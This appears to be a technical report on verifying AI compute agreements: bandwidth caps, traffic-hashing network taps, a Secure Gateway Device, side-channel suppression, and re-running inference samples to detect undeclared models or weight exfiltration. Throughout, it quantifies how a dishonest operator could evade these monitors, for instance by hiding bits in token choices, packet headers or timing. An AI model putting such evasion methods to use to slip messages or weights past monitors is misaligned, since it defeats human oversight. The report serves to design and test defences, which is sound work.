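Any of the caps would stop ordinary training. Only the strictest would also stop training that uses the best methods Scher and Thiergart consider likely, and it leaves the least room for images and other bulky data. Lucid Computing set its cap at about twice the traffic of the heaviest legitimate mix it modeled, so that honest operators would not notice it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that training will ever need as little traffic as inference, but they expect the parties would have to adjust the cap as methods improve.

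### Pods too small for the next model

Lucid Computing can set a generous cap because its design relies mainly on limiting the size of each pod. Each pod would have just enough memory to run the largest permitted model, which the company assumes has 6 trillion weights and runs on 72 chips. Training needs several times more memory than inference because the chips must also store gradients and other working data for each weight. Training one copy of a model ten times larger would therefore require 36 to 71 pods.

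The operator would then have to divide each copy's layers among pods, which would have to pass along intermediate results for every token. DiLoCo doesn't help, since it reduces only the traffic between copies. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 pods arranged this way under their cap could train on only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the results a hundredfold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 2.6 million per second.

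Lucid Computing adds a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so most intermediate results would reach a pod holding the wrong layers. Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long as without the restrictions. An AI model produced that analysis, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it. The slowdown could fall to 25-fold if the operator could put all the pods with the same layers behind one router, so the design calls for pods to be assigned to routers at random, under the auditors' control.

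The restrictions also burden honest operators. AI agents often search the web or run code, and under this design those tools would have to run outside the pods.

The 350-fold estimate covers only models too large to train in one pod. Lucid Computing says the cap and the router would still keep smaller models from training efficiently across many pods. The table suggests they would not do so for a model of 671 billion weights, which a 72-chip pod of this kind has enough memory to train. Random routing would not hinder training much either, because every copy of the model needs the same combined update and it does not matter which pod receives it first.

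### Reporting a limit and enforcing one

In the two-server test, software on the operator's own machines measured and reported the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily fake the readings. The software could also miss short bursts of traffic because it sampled only every 15 seconds, and it did not cover every network connection. They see such software as a cheap first step for companies that want to build confidence within one country. They estimate that setting it up would take a few person-weeks, but they do not consider their version secure enough for real use.

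A hardware limiter blocks excess data, so it does not depend on honest reports. In 2026 Amodo Design, the firm that tested memory wipes, built a prototype that limits the traffic of each compute tray with a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network device with its own processor, separate from the server's main one. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU can handle 400 gigabits per second. A DPU can hold traffic to the limit whatever software the tray runs, as long as the operator cannot reprogram the device or route data around it.

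The two sides might not trust each other's limiters. Lucid Computing suggests placing two in a row, one made by each side, so that data can move only as fast as the stricter one allows. The operator can encrypt everything that passes through, since the limiters only have to count bytes. The amount of traffic might still reveal something about the models, but far less than the contents would.

An undeclared link could still let a pod join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing would also have inspectors open the servers to look for hidden network parts, and would use cameras to guard the cables. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that, with a year's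 notice, governments could securely remove the fast links altogether or limit them to 100 kilobits per second.

### What a cap lets through

Limiting the links between pods does not restrict training inside a single pod. At the useful speed per chip assumed earlier, a pod of 128 chips would take over seven months to perform 10^24 FLOP. The 72-chip pod in Lucid Computing's design uses much faster chips and would take about 40 days. The permitted pods would therefore have to shrink as chips improve, but smaller pods make it less efficient to run large models.

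Fine-tuning needs far less computation. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which the 128 chips could finish in under two and a half hours. Some fine-tuning methods also adjust only a small fraction of the weights, so pods sharing such a run would have much less data to exchange.

The cap's effect on reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which fits under the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes an operator that generates attempts with the 95% of its computing that is under verification and calculates the updates with the other 5% at secret sites. The monitored pods would need new weights after each update, and the cap would slow their delivery. A complete set for the 671-billion-weight model would take over 15 days at 1 megabyte per second but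 three hours at 125 megabytes per second. Relaxing the cap on incoming data to speed up model loading would remove this obstacle, unless the verifier checked which weights were arriving.

Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes. Producing this text is inference, so if it came to take up most of the computation needed to make a new model, a cap on the links between machines would hardly slow the work.

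A cap also does not stop harmful inference. Scher and Thiergart note that very small pods, of perhaps four chips, could make the largest models inefficient to run. But any model that fits in a pod can run at full speed, whether or not a regulator has approved it and whatever its users ask of it. The number of bytes leaving a pod does not show which model produced them, so a verifier that needs to identify the model has to record the traffic as well as measure its volume.

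## Recording the traffic that enters and leaves

A verifier can't record the traffic by copying it, because it includes the operator's secrets and its customers' conversations. Cankaya's design therefore separates recording from checking. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, compute a fingerprint of everything that passes. The operator keeps the contents, and the verifier later picks random pieces for examination.

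The taps can be simple because they only have to copy and fingerprint data. Inspectors can do the difficult analysis later and repeat it when they have better software, so a cheating operator would have to evade detection by future software as well as today's.

### How a fingerprint fixes a record

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that a computer calculates from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the data from the hash. With the common SHA-256 method, "Hello" gives a hash that begins 185f8db3, while "hello" gives one that begins 2cf24dba. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. A verifier that holds the first hash can't read the message from it, but the operator can't later claim that the message was "hello".

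Simpler checksums do not give this protection. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives the example of CRC32, which is not designed to resist forgery. A forger can change an instruction to transfer 1,000 into one to transfer 9,000 and keep the same CRC32 value by adjusting a few characters of padding.

A commitment must also be long enough to make chance matches unlikely. If there are N possible hashes, the first match comes on average after

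√(πN / 2)

different inputs. A 400-gigabit link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets (the units in which networks send data) per second. At that rate, two packets would share a 64-bit hash after about nine seconds. With 128 bits, it would take about 1,200 years.

Very short messages need extra protection, because the verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. A language model may have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could read every answer using a table of 200,000 hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, that is enough to guess almost seven tokens in a row. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or computing each hash over 100 packets.

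### One request, from the cable to the record

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs in the data center.

1. The request arrives in encrypted form, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. The tap sits just behind the gateway.
2. The tap computes one hash for each group of packets. It does not interpret the contents, so a group may contain this request, part of another user's request and a command from an engineer.
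3. The hash travels to the verifier over an optical fiber, and the operator receives a copy. Both sides note when it arrived. The tap itself sends no timestamps, because their last digits could conceal a message.
4. The operator computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The chips produce an answer, which leaves through the tap and goes through the same steps.
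6. The operator stores the plain traffic and updates a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request, answer or file.

The manifest is part of the operator's declaration, and the verifier does not have to trust it. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. A 120-token answer leaves the data center, followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and exactly those 150 tokens, packed as they were when sent. The data go to an isolated auditing environment inside the building, so the verifier never sees them.

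The operator fails the challenge if the data are missing or give a different hash. A match proves that the data crossed the cable, but not that the declared model produced them. The verifier has to test that by re-running the work.

The parties also have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would take the most storage, but each check would need little computation. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

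### Where the taps go

Cankaya estimates what it would cost to tap each of the data center's three networks.

| Network | What the taps would cover | Cost as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend (requests, answers and commands) | All traffic | About 0.01% |
| Storage (datasets and saved models) | Possibly all traffic, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute (numbers passing between chips) | Random samples, on optical links only | 0.2–1.5% |

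The frontend is cheap to tap because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Chatbots often send each token separately in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, which comes to 96 megabytes per second for the unit, or about 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 chips. Real frontend traffic also includes files, diagnostics and engineers' commands, and its composition is an open question. Cankaya therefore allowed for 100 times as much traffic and estimated that the parts would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

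Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Tapping the frontend easily meets the stricter target, but tapping all three networks could cost up to about 2%. These estimates exclude guards, enclosures and the auditing environment.

Taps on the frontend network may be enough for monitoring inference. The monitored area can be as small as one pod. Chips that share a model then exchange data inside the pod, while requests, answers and model files cross the tap.

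Training is harder to monitor because the pods have to exchange gradients. One option is to put the whole training cluster inside a single monitored area, but frontend taps would then record little of what happens between the start of the run and its result. The other is to tap the compute and storage networks as well. The compute network carries far too much data to store, so Cankaya proposes storing random samples. The operator can't rely on recalculating the missing data, since even a tiny rounding difference changes the hash. The taps might therefore have to store the sampled numbers rather than just their hashes.

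Verifiers may be unable to record some of the compute traffic. A tap can divert part of the light in an optical fiber, but the shortest links, inside racks, are often copper. To tap copper, a device must read the electrical signal and send it on, which slows the link. Cankaya expects tapping copper to require help from equipment makers and at least a year of preparation before production could start. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a leading training run could take place in one pod without its gradients crossing a tap at the exit. As pods grow, verifiers will depend more on the frontend and storage networks.

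### Sharing a tap without trusting its chips

The tap handles the operator's secrets and produces the verifier's evidence. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that it is a critical point of failure for both parties. The operator fears that a tap made by the verifier will leak secrets, and the verifier fears that one made by the operator will produce false hashes.

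A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but Cankaya advises against trying to build one. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors. The layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

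In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips, and both inspect a few optical parts that contain no electronics. The most important is the splitter, two fibers whose glass cores are fused so that light passes from one into the other. An inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on the fiber leaving the verifier's tap gives the operator a copy of every hash but no way to alter it. If the tap sent part of a user's conversation instead of a hash, the operator would notice that the output did not match its own calculation.

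The tap could still send correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in the color of the light. To prevent this, the operator installs a repeater, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light on its own schedule. But the repeater could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the repeater's output to the verifier's tap, which compares the copy with what it sent.

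Some links have to be one-way, such as the one that carries the verifier's challenges to the auditing environment. An optical isolator lets light pass in only one direction. For extra safety, the sending device can have a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device a sensor but no laser. The operator can also use splitters to check that no light travels backward.

Cankaya also recommends building each tap from several processors with different supply chains. They all hash the same traffic and compare results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. It is still unclear how the processors could report a disagreement without giving a capable state a chance to block or misuse the alarm.

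### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues combined these ideas in a design called the Secure Gateway Device, published in April 2026. It is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables. The device hashes the contents of every packet in both directions and removes hidden messages from everything else.

Each packet has a header that contains addresses and other technical details. The sender can choose some of these details freely, so they can carry information. At 1,000 requests per second, a single free bit in each request would add up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces the freely chosen details with random values and keeps a table of the originals, so that replies still reach the right connection.

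The two sides generate the random values together, because either side alone could choose values that contain a message. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as either side chose at random, and the commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these values in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

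The gateway also holds packets briefly, for example 10 milliseconds, and releases them at a steady rate in a fixed order. Otherwise the operator could signal through the timing or order of packets. Users would hardly notice the delay, since producing one token typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds.

A breakdown would be more disruptive because it would disconnect the chips behind the gateway. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit could earn $100,000 a day, so the gateway has to be at least as reliable as the network around it.

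Hashing the traffic fast enough should not be difficult. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens per second, or about 320 gigabits per second of traffic. They propose hashing this traffic with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second and would take up 13% of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. The estimated hashing speed comes from published results for similar components. The researchers' simulation, written in Python, ran at only 39 megabits per second.

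The operator has to store the plain traffic for as long as the agreement requires. At 200 bytes per token, one year of answers comes to

2 × 10^8 × 200 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.26 × 10^18 bytes,

or 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center but far more than the taps. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes if every token had its own hash, or 2 petabytes with one hash per 100 packets. The estimate is deliberately high, since most of the 200 bytes are the same wrapper every time. If the operator could rebuild the wrappers exactly, it could store three bytes per token, and a year of answers would fit in about 19 petabytes.

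### What can still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the answers. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so a verifier that re-runs an answer may have to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token with the best statistical checks in place. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full speed could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer. Closing the leak depends on the verifier being able to re-run the work exactly.

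Other leaks are much smaller. Faked hardware failures could leak about one kilobit a day, and the researchers expect some further leakage from when connections open and close. Diagnostic data such as chip temperatures also passes through the gateway. Nobody can verify this data by re-running a computation, so the agreement would have to limit how much of it may leave.

The design does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because users can write whatever they like. It also does not establish whether the declared work is permitted or whether the operator has other data centers.

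The gateway also does not directly detect secret work whose results stay inside. An operator could train a model for a month and send out only a short finding. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the chips' time, using power readings, taps on the compute network or the ledger of chip-hours, which the recorded traffic helps to fill in.

### What engineers have built

Similar taps already monitor stock trading. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to record and timestamp its network traffic, partly because traders may try to hide what they do. An exchange can choose a supplier it trusts, but rival states need a tap that works even if one of them made it.

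Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable network switch to build a device that removes messages hidden in packet headers and timing. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a purpose-built FPGA, which is harder to sabotage. Nobody has yet built a version of the device with its functions wired into an FPGA.

Amodo Design has compared how different tapping technologies affect signal strength, reliability and delay. It is now investigating whether a split optical signal stays strong enough at the speeds of the storage and compute networks. The result will largely determine whether taps on those networks can be cheap and quick to install.

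Amodo Design has also tested how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic on a 400-gigabit link. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A BlueField-3, the kind of network processor the firm used to cap traffic, reached only about 162 gigabits per second, because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. The firm concludes that a server on every link would probably be unacceptable in a data center with more than 10,000 links to monitor, and that some verification plans will need custom chips.

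The server results may also overstate the speed of a tap that both sides have to check. The fastest methods were keyed hashes, which prevent forgery only while the key stays secret. In Cankaya's design, the operator recomputes every hash, so it would need the key and could then forge records. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

These results bear on a choice discussed at a Berkeley workshop of about 40 researchers and company representatives. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants weighed programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, against custom FPGAs, which are more secure. Amodo, which plans to build an FPGA prototype, thinks the most important open question is exactly what to hash, since the operator must be able to reproduce the same bytes later.

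Software can test the logic of spot checks without any of this hardware. *Fides*, an open-source testbed, simulates a device that is declared to be running inference but hides one training step in each period. Random checks of the device's records have about a 46% chance of exposing it in any one period, and a chance above 99.7% of exposing it within ten periods. Because the records are simulated, this confirms the statistics but doesn't show that a tap would capture the evidence.

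Larger tests are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

### Keeping every other channel closed

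A tap records only the traffic that passes through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips to be effective. An operator could bypass them with a hidden radio transmitter, a signal on the power lines or a disk in an employee's pocket. The monitored cables therefore have to be the only way for data to enter or leave the building.

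Guards and searches can deal with disks and undeclared cables. Cankaya recommends countering radio and power-line signals with filters on the power supply and jammers that drown out faint transmissions. The verifier would also install sensors that detect suspicious radio signals or sound and send it only an alarm. The best power filters today are made in small numbers, mostly by hand, so equipping many data centers would require a simpler design.

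Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building, but a page of text would take about 16 seconds. An enclosure that limited leaks to this rate could keep a secretly trained model inside, but the operator could still ask it a question and smuggle out the answer. The taps would not reveal this, because every hash of the declared traffic would still match.

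## Re-running samples of inference to check the records

The fingerprints from the taps establish what entered and left the data center, but they don't show which model produced the answers. To find out, the verifier has the isolated auditing environment re-run a sample of the recorded work and compare the results with the recorded answers.

### The procedure and what a match shows

1. The verifier picks some of the fingerprints it has received at random.
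2. The operator gives the auditing environment the matching requests and answers, the model's weights, and the settings it used. The environment checks that these agree with the fingerprints and with the operator's commitment to the weights.
3. The environment runs the model on each request.
4. It compares the results with the recorded answers and tells the verifier whether they match.

Re-running an answer takes less time than producing it, because the chips can read the existing answer together with the request, as in prefill, and calculate in one pass which token the model would have chosen at each position. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* says this is 3 to 10 times as fast as normal generation. Checking the recorded answer this way also keeps one discrepancy from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the re-run generated its own text and chose a different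 token early on, everything after that token would differ too.

A match shows that the declared model, with the declared settings, gives the recorded answer to the recorded request. It does not show which chips produced the answer, whether the answer was harmless, or whether anything else ran. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because an honest operator's chips can give different answers to the same request.

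### Why two honest runs can differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first calculation, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice, so both fours disappear. In the second, the fours are added together first to make 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

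Running a model involves sums with thousands of terms. An AI chip splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The way it splits them depends on its circuits, the software version and the batch, which is the group of requests that the chips process together. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software chooses its calculation routines partly by the size of the batch, which changes with the number of users sending requests at the time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), concluded that these changes in batch size are the main reason AI services give different answers to the same request. In one of the company's tests, a model answered the same request 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and produced 80 different texts.

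Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the same token still ranks highest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can put the other one first, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

### Tolerating small differences

One solution is to accept differences that rounding could explain and look for those it could not. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test of this kind. It relies on the way many AI services add randomness to their answers. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins:

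total = score + T × noise,

where T, the temperature, sets how much randomness the answer contains. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. If the operator records the seed, the re-run can use exactly the same noise, and only differences in the scores remain.

For each position in the answer, the test then calculates

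gap = highest total in the re-run − total of the recorded token.

Suppose the re-run gives "dog" a total of 5.31, "cat" 5.30 and "fish" 3.10. If the recorded token is "dog", the gap is zero. If it is "cat", the gap is 0.01, which rounding easily explains. If it is "fish", the gap is 2.21, which is much harder to explain. The test limits the effect of very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The verifier sets the threshold from honest runs on trusted hardware, for example so that no more than 1% of honest samples exceed it.

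Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens per setup. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens usually matched exactly. They then introduced deviations. The table gives results for the hardest model, with honest runs from two types of chip. Each figure is a score for how well the test separated deviant samples from honest ones at a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

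| Deviation | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored context rounded to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the re-run used the same type of chip and software as the original, the test detected even the small change in temperature within a few thousand tokens. Each additional setup the verifier accepts as honest widens the range of permitted differences. One common program for running models differed from the reference about as much as a setup that rounded its stored context to 8 bits. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance which setups count as honest.

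Recording the seed makes the test harder to fool. A simpler test measures only how probable the recorded text is according to the model. The researchers fooled this simpler test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model, but the test with the seed still detected the degradation. They did not test fine-tuned copies of a model, which a verifier enforcing an approved-model list would particularly want to detect.

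A variant of the method compares numbers from inside the model. The operator saves a compressed version of them as the model runs, and the re-run calculates them again. This variant detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, whereas the test on the text alone needed about 300. But it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests for critical applications.

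The researchers also tried the text-only test on five companies that offered the same openly available model to the public. One company's answers were close to the reference. Three companies' answers diverged from it more than those of the researchers' own 8-bit version did, but two of the three were using an older template for wrapping users' messages, which probably explains much of the difference. A verifier that did not know about the template could have wrongly concluded that those two companies were running a different model.

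Another complication is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The operator would have to record which proposals the large model accepted. Karvonen and colleagues outline a test for this case but have not tried it.

### Messages hidden in the answers

A dishonest server can hide information in any difference that the test tolerates. If the test would accept either of two tokens, the server can send one bit by choosing between them. With k acceptable tokens, it can send log2(k) bits.

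*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds up these bits over whole answers to find the most a server could leak without failing the test. To lower this limit, it sorts unlikely tokens into two classes. A token is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices (for example, the top eight) before the noise was added, and "dangerous" if it was not. For one model with 30 billion weights, this kept the possible leak below 0.5% of what the text could carry, which would slow the theft of a model more than 200-fold. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as under 1%, while the introduction gives it as 0.01%.

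A token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits, and 0.5% of that is about 0.08 bits. This is close to the 0.1 bits per token assumed in the earlier estimate that 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. A 200-fold slowdown therefore protects a small facility much better than a very large one.

The limit also depends on conditions that are harder to meet under a treaty. The log must be complete, the verifier's choice of answers to check must be unpredictable, and the server must not choose its own seeds, or it could pick ones that produce a chosen message. The paper is about an AI company defending itself against an intruder on its servers, so the company can protect the log and the seeds, but under a treaty the operator is the suspect. The taps could secure the log, and the two sides could generate the seeds jointly, as with the Secure Gateway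 Device's random values.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) examined how to turn such a test into a continuous alarm. In honest re-runs of four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens did not match, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token falsely flagged at least 98% of honest series of 250 answers.

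Their alternative accumulates evidence over many answers. It starts at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch between tokens that were not closely tied, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often A is 1 for honest answers. The weight λ sets how strongly the new answer counts, and it depends only on earlier answers. The monitor runs several versions with different definitions of a close tie, averages their results, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to estimate q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

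The monitor caught every simulated server that lacked the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An operator under a treaty would probably have the seed, though, since its servers need it to produce the answers. Servers with the seed could hide a leak by choosing among nearly tied tokens. The monitor still caught them at the higher leak rates on two models, but on the other two it caught almost none within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a facility sending out a million 600-token answers a day would need about 1,200 years to leak a one-terabyte model, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 14 answers.

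### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya takes the opposite approach and tries to remove the differences altogether. Rounding is not random, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. If the operator records everything that determines the order, a re-run should match to the last bit. Cankaya lists five things to record:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format that the operator used;
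- how the operator divided the work among chips, separately for prefill and decode;
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines;
- the size of the batch at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the last is one whole number per step. If the chips handle prefill and decode in the same step, the operator must also record each request's phase and length. The operator must record the seed and the temperature too, since they determine which token the software picks.

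Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia chips with two common, unmodified programs for running models. When these conditions stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical numbers, even on different chips of the same model from different cloud companies. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S) on ordinary processors. In one test, all 71 million intermediate numbers it calculated from a model with 4 billion weights matched the chip's. A state that distrusts its rival's AI chips could therefore check their calculations on its own processors.

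The operator can also commit to a hash of some numbers from late in the calculation. Because these numbers depend on nearly all of the calculation before them, a matching hash confirms the calculation as well as the text. It can also expose undeclared work. If an operator reports a batch of 31 requests but secretly adds another, the rounding may change, and so may the hash. This check can miss added requests, however. In Cankaya's measurements, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

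Exact replay failed for some compressed models. Cankaya traced the failures to routines that let different parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finish, which makes the order unpredictable. In one case, switching to another routine solved the problem. Mixture-of-experts models gave repeatable results on real chips, but the imitation program does not yet cover them. These models use only part of their weights for each token, and they include most leading models. On chips of the H100's generation, prompts shorter than 250 tokens sometimes trigger Nvidia routines whose workings are not public. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips and did not test training.

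Other researchers have found replay less reliable. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token. The paper attributes the differences to the order of operations on the chip but does not identify the routine responsible. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more things to record, including the exact message template, the order of requests and any results the system had kept from earlier requests. It says these controls are necessary but do not guarantee an exact match. A verifier should therefore confirm that honest runs match on the operator's own system before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

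Instead of recording the batch size, the operator could use routines whose results do not depend on it. These can be slow. In *LLM-42* (2026), output fell by 56% when one request in a batch of 11 required them. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant. This lengthened response times by 5.4% to 6.9%, while routines whose results do not depend on the batch more than doubled them. Cankaya reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses such routines in its V4 model and claims that they are only slightly slower. But if the batch size has no effect on the numbers, the verifier cannot use the numbers to detect a hidden request. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose results depend on whatever the verifier needs to check.

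| | Tolerating small differences | Reproducing every bit |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator records | Weights, seed and sampling settings | The same, plus everything that affects the order of additions |
| What one mismatch means | Usually nothing | A false record, a missing setting or a fault |
| Room for hidden messages | Small but usable | None in the choice of tokens, if the operator cannot influence the seed |
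| Main weakness | Misses subtle changes and slow leaks | Fails if the records are incomplete or a routine is unpredictable |

An exact method also makes disputes easier to settle. *Verde* (2025) combines a library that makes every computer calculate in the same way with a referee that can identify a false result if at least one of the parties that ran the job is honest.

### Auditing a million requests a day

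Suppose a facility handles a million requests a day with a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Cankaya cites usage data in which an average request has 5,400 tokens and an average answer 600. The day's work is then about

2 × 10^11 × 6,000 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

If 0.1% of the records are false, the verifier needs 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record. Re-running 3,000 requests takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.3% of the day's work. One AI chip could do this in two and a half hours at the useful speed assumed earlier. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the arithmetic for a slightly larger sample in a day, but that it would take at least 30 if they also had to reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

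Cankaya's sample consists of 50 complete batches of 64 requests, which works well if the false records are scattered. If the operator concentrates them in a few batches, however, the sample is only as good as 50 individual draws, and the chance of detection falls from 96% to about 5%. The verifier can avoid this by drawing requests individually. To reproduce the rounding on real chips, it would then have to run each request in a batch with 63 fillers of suitable length. The fillers' content does not matter, but running them multiplies the computing by 64. The audit would take as much computing as seven chips can do in a day, almost a fifth of the facility's own work. It would take the same amount if the facility were a hundred times as busy.

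The statistical test does not need fillers, but it would raise too many false alarms if the verifier judged each answer separately. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, 3,000 samples would produce about 30 false alarms and only about three real alarms. The verifier would have to either use a much stricter threshold, which would miss more of the subtle changes, or pool the evidence from many answers.

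If all 3,000 samples match, and a false record would always have failed the check, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 of the day's million records are false. After 30 such days it will have checked 90,000 records and can be equally confident that fewer than about 1,000 of the month's 30 million are false. It can also enter nearly all of the declared work as confirmed in the ledger of chip-hours. A thousand false records represent so little computing that they hardly matter for a cap on training, but they could conceal a long conversation with a forbidden model.

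### Matching answers to the approved-model list

The verifier can check that a model is on the approved list without seeing its weights. When the regulator approves a model, the auditing environment calculates a hash of the weights, and only the hash is put on the list. During an audit, the operator loads the weights into the environment again. The environment checks their hash against the list, then uses the same weights to re-run the sampled requests and compares the answers with the records. Both checks are necessary because the operator could load the approved weights after serving a different model, which only the re-run could detect, or load the weights of the unapproved model it served, which only the hash check could detect.

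*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a "model ledger" that would extend this check to normal operation. The ledger is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into a single hash, which changes if any of them changes. Whenever a server loads a model into memory, it calculates the model's hash and looks for it in the ledger. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have encountered, so an attacker would have to break into many systems at once to alter the ledger unnoticed. Under a treaty, the verifier could not trust the operator's servers to perform this check, but it could compare the hashes with those from taps on the storage network.

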